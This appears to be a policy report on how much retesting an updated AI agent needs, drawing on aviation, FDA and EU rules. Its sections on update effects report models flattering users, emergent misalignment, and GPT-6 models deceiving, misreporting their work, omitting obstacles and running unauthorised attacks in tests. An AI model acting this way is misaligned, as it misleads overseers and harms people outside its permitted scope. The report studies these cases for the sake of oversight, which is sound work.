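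The University of Maryland's *Work on the future of regulating autonomous systems published in IEEE Access* argues against general licences for autonomous systems. It holds that these systems are improved versions of products that governments already regulate, so the existing rules for cars, aircraft or medical devices should cover them. This seems right about who should set the standard, since a billing agent has more in common with other billing software than with a drone. But whoever sets the standard still has to decide how much of the old approval still applies after an update.

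### How the three versions handle the same updates

| Change | Agent as pilot | Supervisor as pilot | Model as altered pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Test the agent on the tool and the tasks it affects | Teach the supervisor what the tool can do and how the agent might misuse it | Extend the licence to the new task after testing |
| New instructions | Treat them as new procedures, but also test tasks they weren't meant to affect | Explain the intended change and show where errors have moved | Check which of the old claims about the agent still hold |
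| Fine-tuned model | No clear answer | Practise on tasks where the two versions behave differently | Repeat the tests that supported the old licence |
| New base model | Qualify it in full, as a new pilot | Relearn the agent's weaknesses, perhaps from scratch | Relicense it, perhaps for fewer tasks at first |
| Unannounced change | The record belongs to a different pilot | The supervisor relies on outdated knowledge | Monitoring might detect the change and trigger a retest |

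None of the three comparisons is enough on its own. The agent corresponds reasonably well to the pilot when only the scaffold has changed. When the model has changed, the altered pilot is the better comparison, but it offers much less support for a short course because the aviation rules give credit for the pilot staying the same. Supervisors may need training in either case. All three comparisons fail when a change is unannounced, unless the operator can detect it and so knows to start requalification.

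### What delta requalification assumes

The argument for testing only what changed has five premises:

1. The old qualification was sound.
2. The operator knows what the update changed.
3. Anything not on the list of changes stayed the same.
4. Competence on the old version carries over to the new one.
5. The requalification test predicts how the agent will behave in operation.

If the old qualification was weak, a new one based on a delta test will be weak too. The billing agent had only three reversals in 900 changes, but its true reversal rate could still be nearly 1 percent, and engineers may have approved some bad changes without noticing. Aviation guards against this by admitting pilots to short courses only if they have enough experience and have flown recently.

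Changes to a scaffold are easier to identify than changes to a model. An engineer can compare two sets of tools or instructions line by line. The developer of a new model can describe its training data and methods, but that description doesn't list which behaviours changed. The FAA defines an aircraft's configuration by physical features that pilots can distinguish, but a model's weights have no comparable part that someone can inspect and find unchanged, as they could with a hydraulic system.

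Differences training relies mainly on the assumption that everything else stayed the same, which justifies not testing the rest. For aircraft, this assumption has some physical support. Moving a radio panel doesn't normally affect the landing gear, although MCAS showed that systems can interact in ways the people setting the training grade don't know about. Whether a small change to a model leaves the rest of its behaviour alone is a factual question, and the answer could depend on the kind of update.

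Even with a complete list of changes, an operator wouldn't know whether the updated agent can still do its job. The operator could measure this with a counterpart of the T2 test, running the new model in the old scaffold.

The final premise applies to any test, but a shorter test depends on it more. A billing agent might repair every fault in a tidy test set and then mishandle a customer record with two conflicting addresses. Line-oriented flying in T3 is meant to expose this kind of gap.

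The five premises aren't independent, because an overlooked difference undermines both the list and the assumption about everything that isn't on it. If they were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. Although the premises are linked, they need different safeguards. A full exam like the one in Airbus's short courses helps if the list is incomplete, but helps much less if the test doesn't resemble real work.

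### Shared weights and repeated tests

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, a feature with no close equivalent among pilots. An operator with 1,000 copies can therefore test the model once instead of examining 1,000 candidates, but any fault in the weights is in every copy. If 1 percent of pilots would mishandle a certain failure, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about ten such pilots. If an updated model has a 1 percent chance of having the same weakness, the expected number of copies with it is also ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

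Copies of a model won't necessarily all fail on the same day, because a model's output can vary from run to run. Copies in different scaffolds may also behave differently, so a test in one company's scaffold doesn't fully cover another's. Still, a company that uses one copy to review another's work shouldn't count the review as the kind of independent check that a captain and first officer can provide for each other.

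Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, points out that a company can test, monitor and update a whole robotaxi fleet together, so fixes spread as fast as the software can be distributed. But he also reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. In a fleet, it makes sense to look first for a common cause, rather than for 20 separate cases of carelessness as a city might with human drivers.

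Changing supplier may not remove the fault either. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi failed to detect a pedestrian trapped underneath it and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Eight months later, a Waymo car snagged a metal barrier while turning, kept moving and scraped five parked vehicles. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stopped. Bauranov wants regulators to require every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour once one operator's cars have shown it. Under a comparable rule for AI agents, a failure at one company would add a test to the requalification of every company's agents.

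The other difference is that an operator can test a model thousands of times, which makes rare problems much easier to find than with a handful of pilots. If an agent fails on one task in 1,000, running it on 3,000 representative tasks gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The operator can also run the old and new versions on the same tasks from the same starting point and count the regressions. Because the model can be reset after every run, the operator doesn't need new subjects after a failed test, whereas the FAA does for T3.

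Repeated testing makes it easier to tune an agent until it passes, so the operator would need to withhold some tasks from whoever makes the adjustments. Repeated testing also can't make up for situations missing from the tests, such as the sensor failure that set off MCAS.

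## Whether a small update to a model changes its behaviour only a little

A company that tests an updated AI agent only on the listed changes assumes that nothing else has changed. Engineers can usually explain why a change to one part of an aircraft doesn't affect another part, but they usually can't do this for an AI model. Several updates have changed behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Tracing the effects of a change

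An aircraft part affects the rest of the aircraft through a limited number of physical connections. A new radio panel, for example, draws power, adds weight, gives off heat and exchanges signals with a few other units. Engineers can use a wiring diagram and inspect the part to follow each connection and check how far its effects reach, though they sometimes miss one.

Boeing's engineers could trace even the effects of MCAS, because they had designed the system. But the information didn't reach the board that set the training grade.

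A language model has no separate component for billing or for politeness. Training adjusts its weights, and the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Suppose a developer trains a model for one small step on an example *a*. Let *L*(*a*) be the model's error on that example, ∇*L*(*a*) the list of slopes showing how the error changes with each weight, and *η* the size of the step. In the simplest form of training, the step changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*a*). To a first approximation, the model's error on any other example *b* then changes by

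Δ*L*(*b*) ≈ −*η* ∇*L*(*a*) · ∇*L*(*b*)

This is zero only if the two lists of slopes are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Training on *a* also improves *b* if the lists point in similar directions, and makes *b* worse if they point in opposing directions. A developer could calculate this for any pair of examples, but only after thinking of *b* as a case to check.

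A small enough training step changes every answer only slightly, but training takes a great many steps, and their effects can add up. A developer who calls an update small may mean only that it has a narrow purpose or uses little new data, and neither limits how far the effects spread.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, when it began rolling out another on 24 April 2025. The company expected this one to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

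The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model also generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to launch the model based on the users' reactions. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage.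 The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The FAA's method of grading each difference and taking the highest grade would probably have given the GPT-4o update a low grade, since no single change looked serious. The FAA does ask its board to consider differences in combination, but with an aircraft the board can at least reason about which ones a pilot will meet at the same time. The changes in the GPT-4o update combined during training, before anyone could observe the result.

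The description of the update was still useful. Someone who read that the model would now learn from users' ratings might have predicted that it would become more agreeable, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem. The company has since said that it will add such tests, block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative, and treat no launch as "small".

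### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues produced a side effect that would have been much harder to predict. They fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models learned to write insecure code and also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways when given general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming.

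In the researchers' comparison tests, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code didn't develop it either when the examples presented the code as educational. The main entry in a list of differences, "trained on insecure code", might therefore have been the same for a harmful update and a harmless one. To grade the two updates correctly, the list's writer would have had to know how much the stated reason for the code mattered.

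A company might accidentally train a commercial model on bad code presented as good, for example by fine-tuning its billing agent on old repairs without noticing that many had security holes. The experiment doesn't show how many such examples it would take to cause harm. Because some models were affected more than others, a developer that had tested a set of training data on one model would have to test it again on another.

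### Correct answers lost in ordinary updates

Most updates have less dramatic effects than these, but they do cause regressions, which researchers also call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured negative flips in image recognition as a share of all test cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them across the text classification tasks it examined, and described checking for them as often long and painful. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language model updates, reported negative flip rates above 60 percent for some combinations of update and task.

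*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive, publicly downloadable models, each with seven to nine billion weights. Both versions answered the same questions, always choosing the most probable next word so that the answers were reproducible. Sheng and Lu defined the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. This equals 1 − *C*, where *C* is the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues.

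| Update | Type of update | Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy, in points | Correct answers lost: MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Minor | −0.6 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Minor | +1.8 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Minor | +8.2 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | New generation | +2.1 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
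| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | New generation | +14.2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions, GSM8K of school-level word problems in mathematics, MATH of harder mathematics problems and MBPP of short programming tasks.

A model's average score can stay almost the same while many of its individual answers change. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions fell by only 0.6 points, or about 18 questions. But 277 answers changed from right to wrong and about 259 from wrong to right, more than 500 in all. *MUSCLE* found more negative flips (right answers that became wrong) in updates that improved performance less. An update that barely changes the average can therefore be among the riskiest for an operator who relied on particular things the old version got right.

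The type of update is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, too. Sheng and Lu classed the change from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 as minor, yet the new version failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had answered correctly. The move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 was a change of generation, but the new version failed only 180 of the 3,437 that its predecessor had answered correctly. Mistral 0.2 was already weak at mathematics, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who ranked these two updates by version number would have put them in the wrong order for mathematics.

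Some of the lost answers were probably never reliable. If two versions both guess at four-option questions, the new one will lose about three-quarters of the old one's lucky answers. Sheng and Lu checked whether the old version had been less confident about the answers that later flipped. They scored how well low confidence predicted a flip, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect prediction. On MMLU-Pro, the score ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, so the flips were concentrated among low-confidence answers. On two sets of programming tasks, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, often little better than chance. For a billing agent that repairs software, the old version's confidence may therefore not show which abilities are likely to survive an update.

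They also tried to predict the flips from the new version's confidence and from several measures of how much the update had changed the model's output. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while measures that compared the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Combining the predictors rarely helped.

The models in this study are small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu tested single answers without a separate reasoning phase. An agent that works through many steps might notice a mistake and recover, or one mistake might spoil all the later steps. If an update makes an agent newly fail at 1 percent of steps and the agent never recovers, it will newly fail at about 18 percent of 20-step tasks. Direct evidence on agents comes mostly from developers' and governments' safety tests, which focus on serious misbehaviour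 rather than routine work.

### Staying within scope: the GPT-6 models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking back for instructions.

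Judging by its version number, GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest update. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it improved by being less likely to stop before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Persistence and staying within scope both depend on what the agent does when something blocks it. A list of improvements might mention only that the agent gives up less often, and a company that tested just that would see an improvement but could miss a change in how well the agent stays within scope.

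OpenAI found the problem by testing, then said it would investigate the cause. So even with the training data, methods and weights, it had measured a regression but did not have a full explanation for it. A customer with only the release notes would be in a much weaker position.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared GPT-6 Astra with two earlier OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise that involved no live systems. AISI recorded how often each model carried out a complete attack on software it had no permission to target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI reworded the instructions to make the limits clearer.

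GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission, which the earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A supervisor who had worked only with GPT-5.6 Sol would not have seen how the agent interprets a vague answer, because that model never asked for permission.

AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity, and the models may have behaved differently because they detected the simulation, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. The move from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 also isn't a small update, so the comparison is better evidence about how to measure changes in behaviour than about how large they are after a small update.

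OpenAI's own comparison of the same two models suggests the opposite. In a simulation based on its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 across 54,218 tasks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI concluded that the new model was better at staying within its authorised scope. But in the same simulation, monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

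The two results are compatible because OpenAI's tasks resemble everyday programming, while AISI designed a situation in which overstepping was a serious possibility. An update can make an agent safer in routine work and more dangerous in an unusual situation, so no single figure for how much its behaviour changed would suit every operator. For the billing company, OpenAI's test is closer to the agent's normal work, but AISI's is more relevant to how much access the agent should have when nobody is watching.

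### How much stays the same

Many updates leave most behaviour intact. Qwen 3 correctly answered more than 97 percent of the GSM8K questions that its predecessor got right. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models broke the rules in AISI's security tests at rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 475 runs. If AISI ran the others about as often, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

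However, models that behave alike on one measure can still differ on another. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look nearly identical in those rule-breaking tests, but in the simulated exercise one never completed an unauthorised attack and the other did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 after holding back GPT-6.1, shows a similar mix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models as better at professional work, coding and computer use, at lower cost. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety document. In most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, particularly on agents' work. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports and easier to trick into answering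 high-risk requests. In response, OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse.

For the billing company, the omissions could matter more than everything that stayed the same. If its engineers have stopped reading the agent's small changes and rely on its reports, they can't supervise it as well once it mentions fewer problems, even if it repairs faults as well as before. Even when an update preserves 95 percent of an agent's behaviour, the company needs to know what changed in the other 5 percent.

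Developers can also make updates less disruptive. *MUSCLE* trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to keep a new model compatible with the old one. For one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the negative flip rate of 10.3 percent by about 41 percent. For an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on another task, the rate rose slightly from 3.1 percent. The method helped most when the two versions had similar average performance, so it may be most useful for the updates that look smallest. But a developer can preserve behaviour only on the tasks it thought to include.

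Another possibility is to keep the old version running for some tasks. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10 percent of tasks that seemed most at risk back to the old model. In the best case they examined, this recovered five of the 17 programming answers that the old model had got right and the new one had got wrong, and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In another case, it recovered more than a quarter of the lost answers but reduced overall accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model failed some tasks that the new one would have got right.

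### Comparing two versions directly

An operator that can run both versions on the same tasks doesn't have to assume that a small update changes behaviour only a little. This paired testing corresponds to the FAA's T2 test. The billing company would give both versions the same 2,000 faults and examine every case in which the results differ. It would find regressions that are offset by improvements in the average, without needing to know why the update caused them.

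The comparison requires the old version, which the developer may already have retired. The company could save the old agent's work in advance, but then it couldn't test the old version on new tasks. A model may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. Running each version several times on each task helps distinguish a regression from an unlucky attempt.

Serious failures are often too rare for a small test to find. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, a test of 3,000 tasks would produce about two serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and four for GPT-5.6 Sol, far too few to tell which model is better. OpenAI could tell them apart because it used 18 times as many tasks. AISI instead built a situation that made overstepping much more likely, but to do so it relied partly on what earlier incidents had revealed. Both kinds of paired testing measure only what somebody has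 decided to test, so OpenAI could have compared the old and new GPT-4o on thousands of mathematics questions without learning anything about flattery.

### Looking for changes that nobody listed

Model diffing is a group of methods for finding changes between two versions of a model without specifying the changes in advance. The simplest method is to compare outputs. Sheng and Lu calculated how far each update had shifted the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers to each MMLU-Pro question. Among questions that the old version had answered correctly, the size of the shift identified the regressions almost perfectly, with scores of 0.94 to 1.00. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer has to change to become wrong. Across all questions, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because many answers had changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

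So comparing outputs works well for finding what changed, but not for judging whether the change was bad. The billing company could still save work by having software pick out the cases where the two versions behave differently, so that engineers read only those. But the comparison would miss any behaviour that the sample of tasks never prompts.

Other methods compare the internal activity of the two versions. A crosscoder is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct the activity of both versions from a single list of features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Most features appear in both versions. A feature that appears in only one may reflect something the update added or removed. Researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly, then amplify the feature to see how the model's behaviour changes.

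*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that model diffing can reveal "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers. Previous work had shown its practical value only for comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. The paper extends the method to models with different architectures, partly by reserving some features exclusively for each model. This extension would be necessary if an agent moved to a base model with a different architecture.

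The success rate depends heavily on the method. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoders on 10 models that researchers had altered by narrow fine-tuning, some of which had emergent misalignment. Its new method found a feature related to the altered behaviour in all 10 models. An earlier method did so in six, and two versions of a third did so in five and four. The new method's result is encouraging, but the researchers knew that each model had been altered and what would confirm a finding. An auditor examining an ordinary update would have neither advantage, and might find hundreds of differences without knowing which ones matter.

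A clean result is also hard to interpret, because an auditor using the earlier method would have found nothing relevant in four models whose behaviour had changed. Crosscoders also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that use a model through a developer's online service don't usually have. These companies would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to do the comparison and report the results.

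### Grading an update from its description

The FAA's board can skip a flight test if analysis shows that a change doesn't affect handling. This requires someone to be able to work out from the change itself what stayed the same. Engineers can sometimes do this for an agent's scaffold. If the company removes the agent's access to the refund system, and engineers confirm that no other route to it exists, they know that the agent can't issue refunds. They would still have to test whether losing the tool changes how the agent handles customers who are owed money.

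No comparable argument is available for most changes to a model's weights. The descriptions of the updates to GPT-4o and Mistral would have supported low grades, but the measurements didn't. A description can be a good reason to raise a grade or add a test, as news of the thumbs-up signal should have been for GPT-4o, but it is a poor reason to lower a grade because it can't show that behaviour it doesn't mention is unchanged.

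Measured behaviour is therefore the better basis for a grade, but the grade can cover only the kinds of behaviour that somebody measured. AISI's researchers said that how to spot failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. Until it is answered, the billing company could reasonably restore the agent's autonomy for the kinds of repair on which it has compared both versions, while its engineers keep reading samples of the agent's work to catch failures the tests missed.

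## Existing rules that sort AI updates by the size of the change

Regulators of medical devices and AI systems already have to decide when an updated system needs new approval. Their rules differ from aviation's in what triggers a review, who grades the change, and whether the grade is based on a description of the update, the computing power used to make it, or the updated system's test results.

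### Medical devices and change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses AI. A manufacturer that changes a device must generally apply again if the change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its product every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly.

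A law of December 2022 created another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA approves them along with the device. The manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for a change that is consistent with the plan, provided the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

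The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model and testing the result, with pass marks fixed in advance. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, it can release the retrained version without applying to the FDA again if tests show that the version gives significantly fewer false alarms and that its detection rate for real emergencies is no more than a stated margin below the original's. For example, if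 the original detects 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, the retrained version must detect at least 88 percent.

In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that false alarms and detection haven't changed, but that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's stated uses. Even though the new version isn't worse on anything the manufacturer measured and may well be better, this requires a new application, because the plan didn't mention prediction or include a way to test it.

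An AI agent would be harder to handle this way because it may start using a new ability during its ordinary work, whereas the monitor's manufacturer decides whether to offer prediction as a feature.

The manufacturer must follow the protocol as well as the list of changes. In a third FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it specified. It too needs a new application. Significant departures from a plan can also lead to seizure of the device or a court injunction.

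The monitor's manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device, not with the version before it. If each version could be two points worse than its predecessor, five updates could reduce the detection rate from 90 to 80 percent without breaking the rule. With the original as the reference, the rate can't fall below 88 percent, however many updates there are. For a similar reason, the FAA tells applicants to choose a base aircraft that reveals accumulated changes, but the FDA's comparison is easier to enforce because the margin is a number.

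The version used as the reference can still change. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, other manufacturers can use it as their reference.

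The FDA reviews the plan, but the manufacturer runs the later tests and decides whether an update has passed. In an aviation evaluation, the board selects the test pilots and judges the results itself. The pass marks fixed in advance limit the manufacturer's freedom, and so does the FDA's position that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

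### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. An agent that only repairs billing software probably wouldn't be high-risk, but the same agent might be if a company used it to screen applicants.

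*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that an update requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

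Under Article 43(4), reproduced in SpringLex (2024), a change to a system that continues to learn after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The FDA's change plans are similar, but the FDA specifies a plan's contents in much more detail.

CERRE illustrates the difficulties with the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear. The retailer might retrain the model on the last 12 months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups of people. Or it might lower the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist, which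 changes the results without changing the model.

In one variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. This is the billing company's situation in a high-risk setting. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated such an update. A provider therefore has a reason to define the first assessment broadly, to cover more later changes. The FDA has more control over this because it reviews each planned change along with its test.

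When a modified product needs a new conformity assessment, the manufacturer can skip tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites. Like a pilot's differences training, this exemption assumes that the rest stayed the same. For a new AI model, the provider would need more than a description of the update to show that.

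An update to one AI system can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. Judged alone, the update probably isn't substantial. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the other two systems may perform worse because their providers validated them with the old scores. An operator with several AI agents would have the same problem if it retested only the one that changed.

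A series of small updates can also escape review. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether updates that were individually minor have together become substantial. Otherwise, it favours leaving routine updates outside the rules so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of a substantial update, gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. Still, a periodic check seems a reasonable compromise, because it would catch gradual change without requiring a full assessment of every update.

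The provider first judges whether its own change is substantial. National authorities enforce the rules, and independent assessors called notified bodies will have a role in reassessments. The Act has no standard set of tests for sorting updates, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says these amendments mainly moved deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.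 A company with an old recruitment system will therefore have a reason to describe its updates as minor, much as Boeing had a reason to seek Level B for the MAX.

### Computing power as a measure of change

The EU uses a different test for companies that modify general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

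The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission uses this threshold as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a company doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

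Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a customer fine-tuning all of the model's weights would need about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A company's entire archive of billing repairs would be a tiny fraction of that. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some models behave harmfully in general conversation, and a data set large enough to cause this can still be far too small to reach the Commission's threshold.

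The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the developer later builds on the same large training run, including a fine-tuned version, is part of the same model's life cycle. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would therefore not have counted as a new model under these guidelines.

The Commission designed the threshold to decide who is responsible for a model, not whether its behaviour has changed. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said businesses making only small modifications shouldn't be unduly burdened with all the obligations. For most models, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model poses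 systemic risk, the company must meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission.

A company can calculate the computing power used in training before it starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards, without anyone having to agree on what counts as an important change in behaviour. But an operator that used computing power to decide how much to retest an agent would miss harmful changes that needed very little training. It would also miss changes to the scaffold, such as giving an agent access to customers' payment details, because they require no training.

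### When developers test their own models again

AI developers have their own rules for when a model needs another round of safety testing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if it had at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

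The six-month condition covered small improvements made without a large training run. Both conditions only determined when to test. Anthropic then used the test results, rather than the amount of computing power, to decide which safeguards the model needed.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with one based on regular risk reports. If the company releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publicly explain how the new model affects the report's analysis. This test relies more on Anthropic's judgement than the earlier test of a fourfold increase in compute, but it allows the company to consider any evidence about the model.

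The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers deployment changes that make an existing model's earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing, so it needs to run at least a short test on every update to know which ones require the full evaluation.

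These policies mainly concern whether a model has become capable enough to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. A loss of reliability on routine work wouldn't normally trigger them. An update that made the billing agent worse at repairs or less candid in its reports could pass without extra testing under these rules, though the developer might test for such problems separately.

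### How the rules compare with aviation

| Rules | What triggers review | Who grades the change | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA difference levels | A new or modified aircraft with differences that matter to pilots | The board, starting from the manufacturer's proposal | Description and analysis, with pilot tests where needed |
| FDA change plans | A significant change that is outside the plan or doesn't follow its protocol | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer judges each update | Description of the change and test results |
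| EU substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider or modifier first, with national authorities enforcing the rules | Comparison with the first assessment, with no standard tests |
| EU compute threshold | Modification of another company's general-purpose model | The company that modifies it | Computing power |
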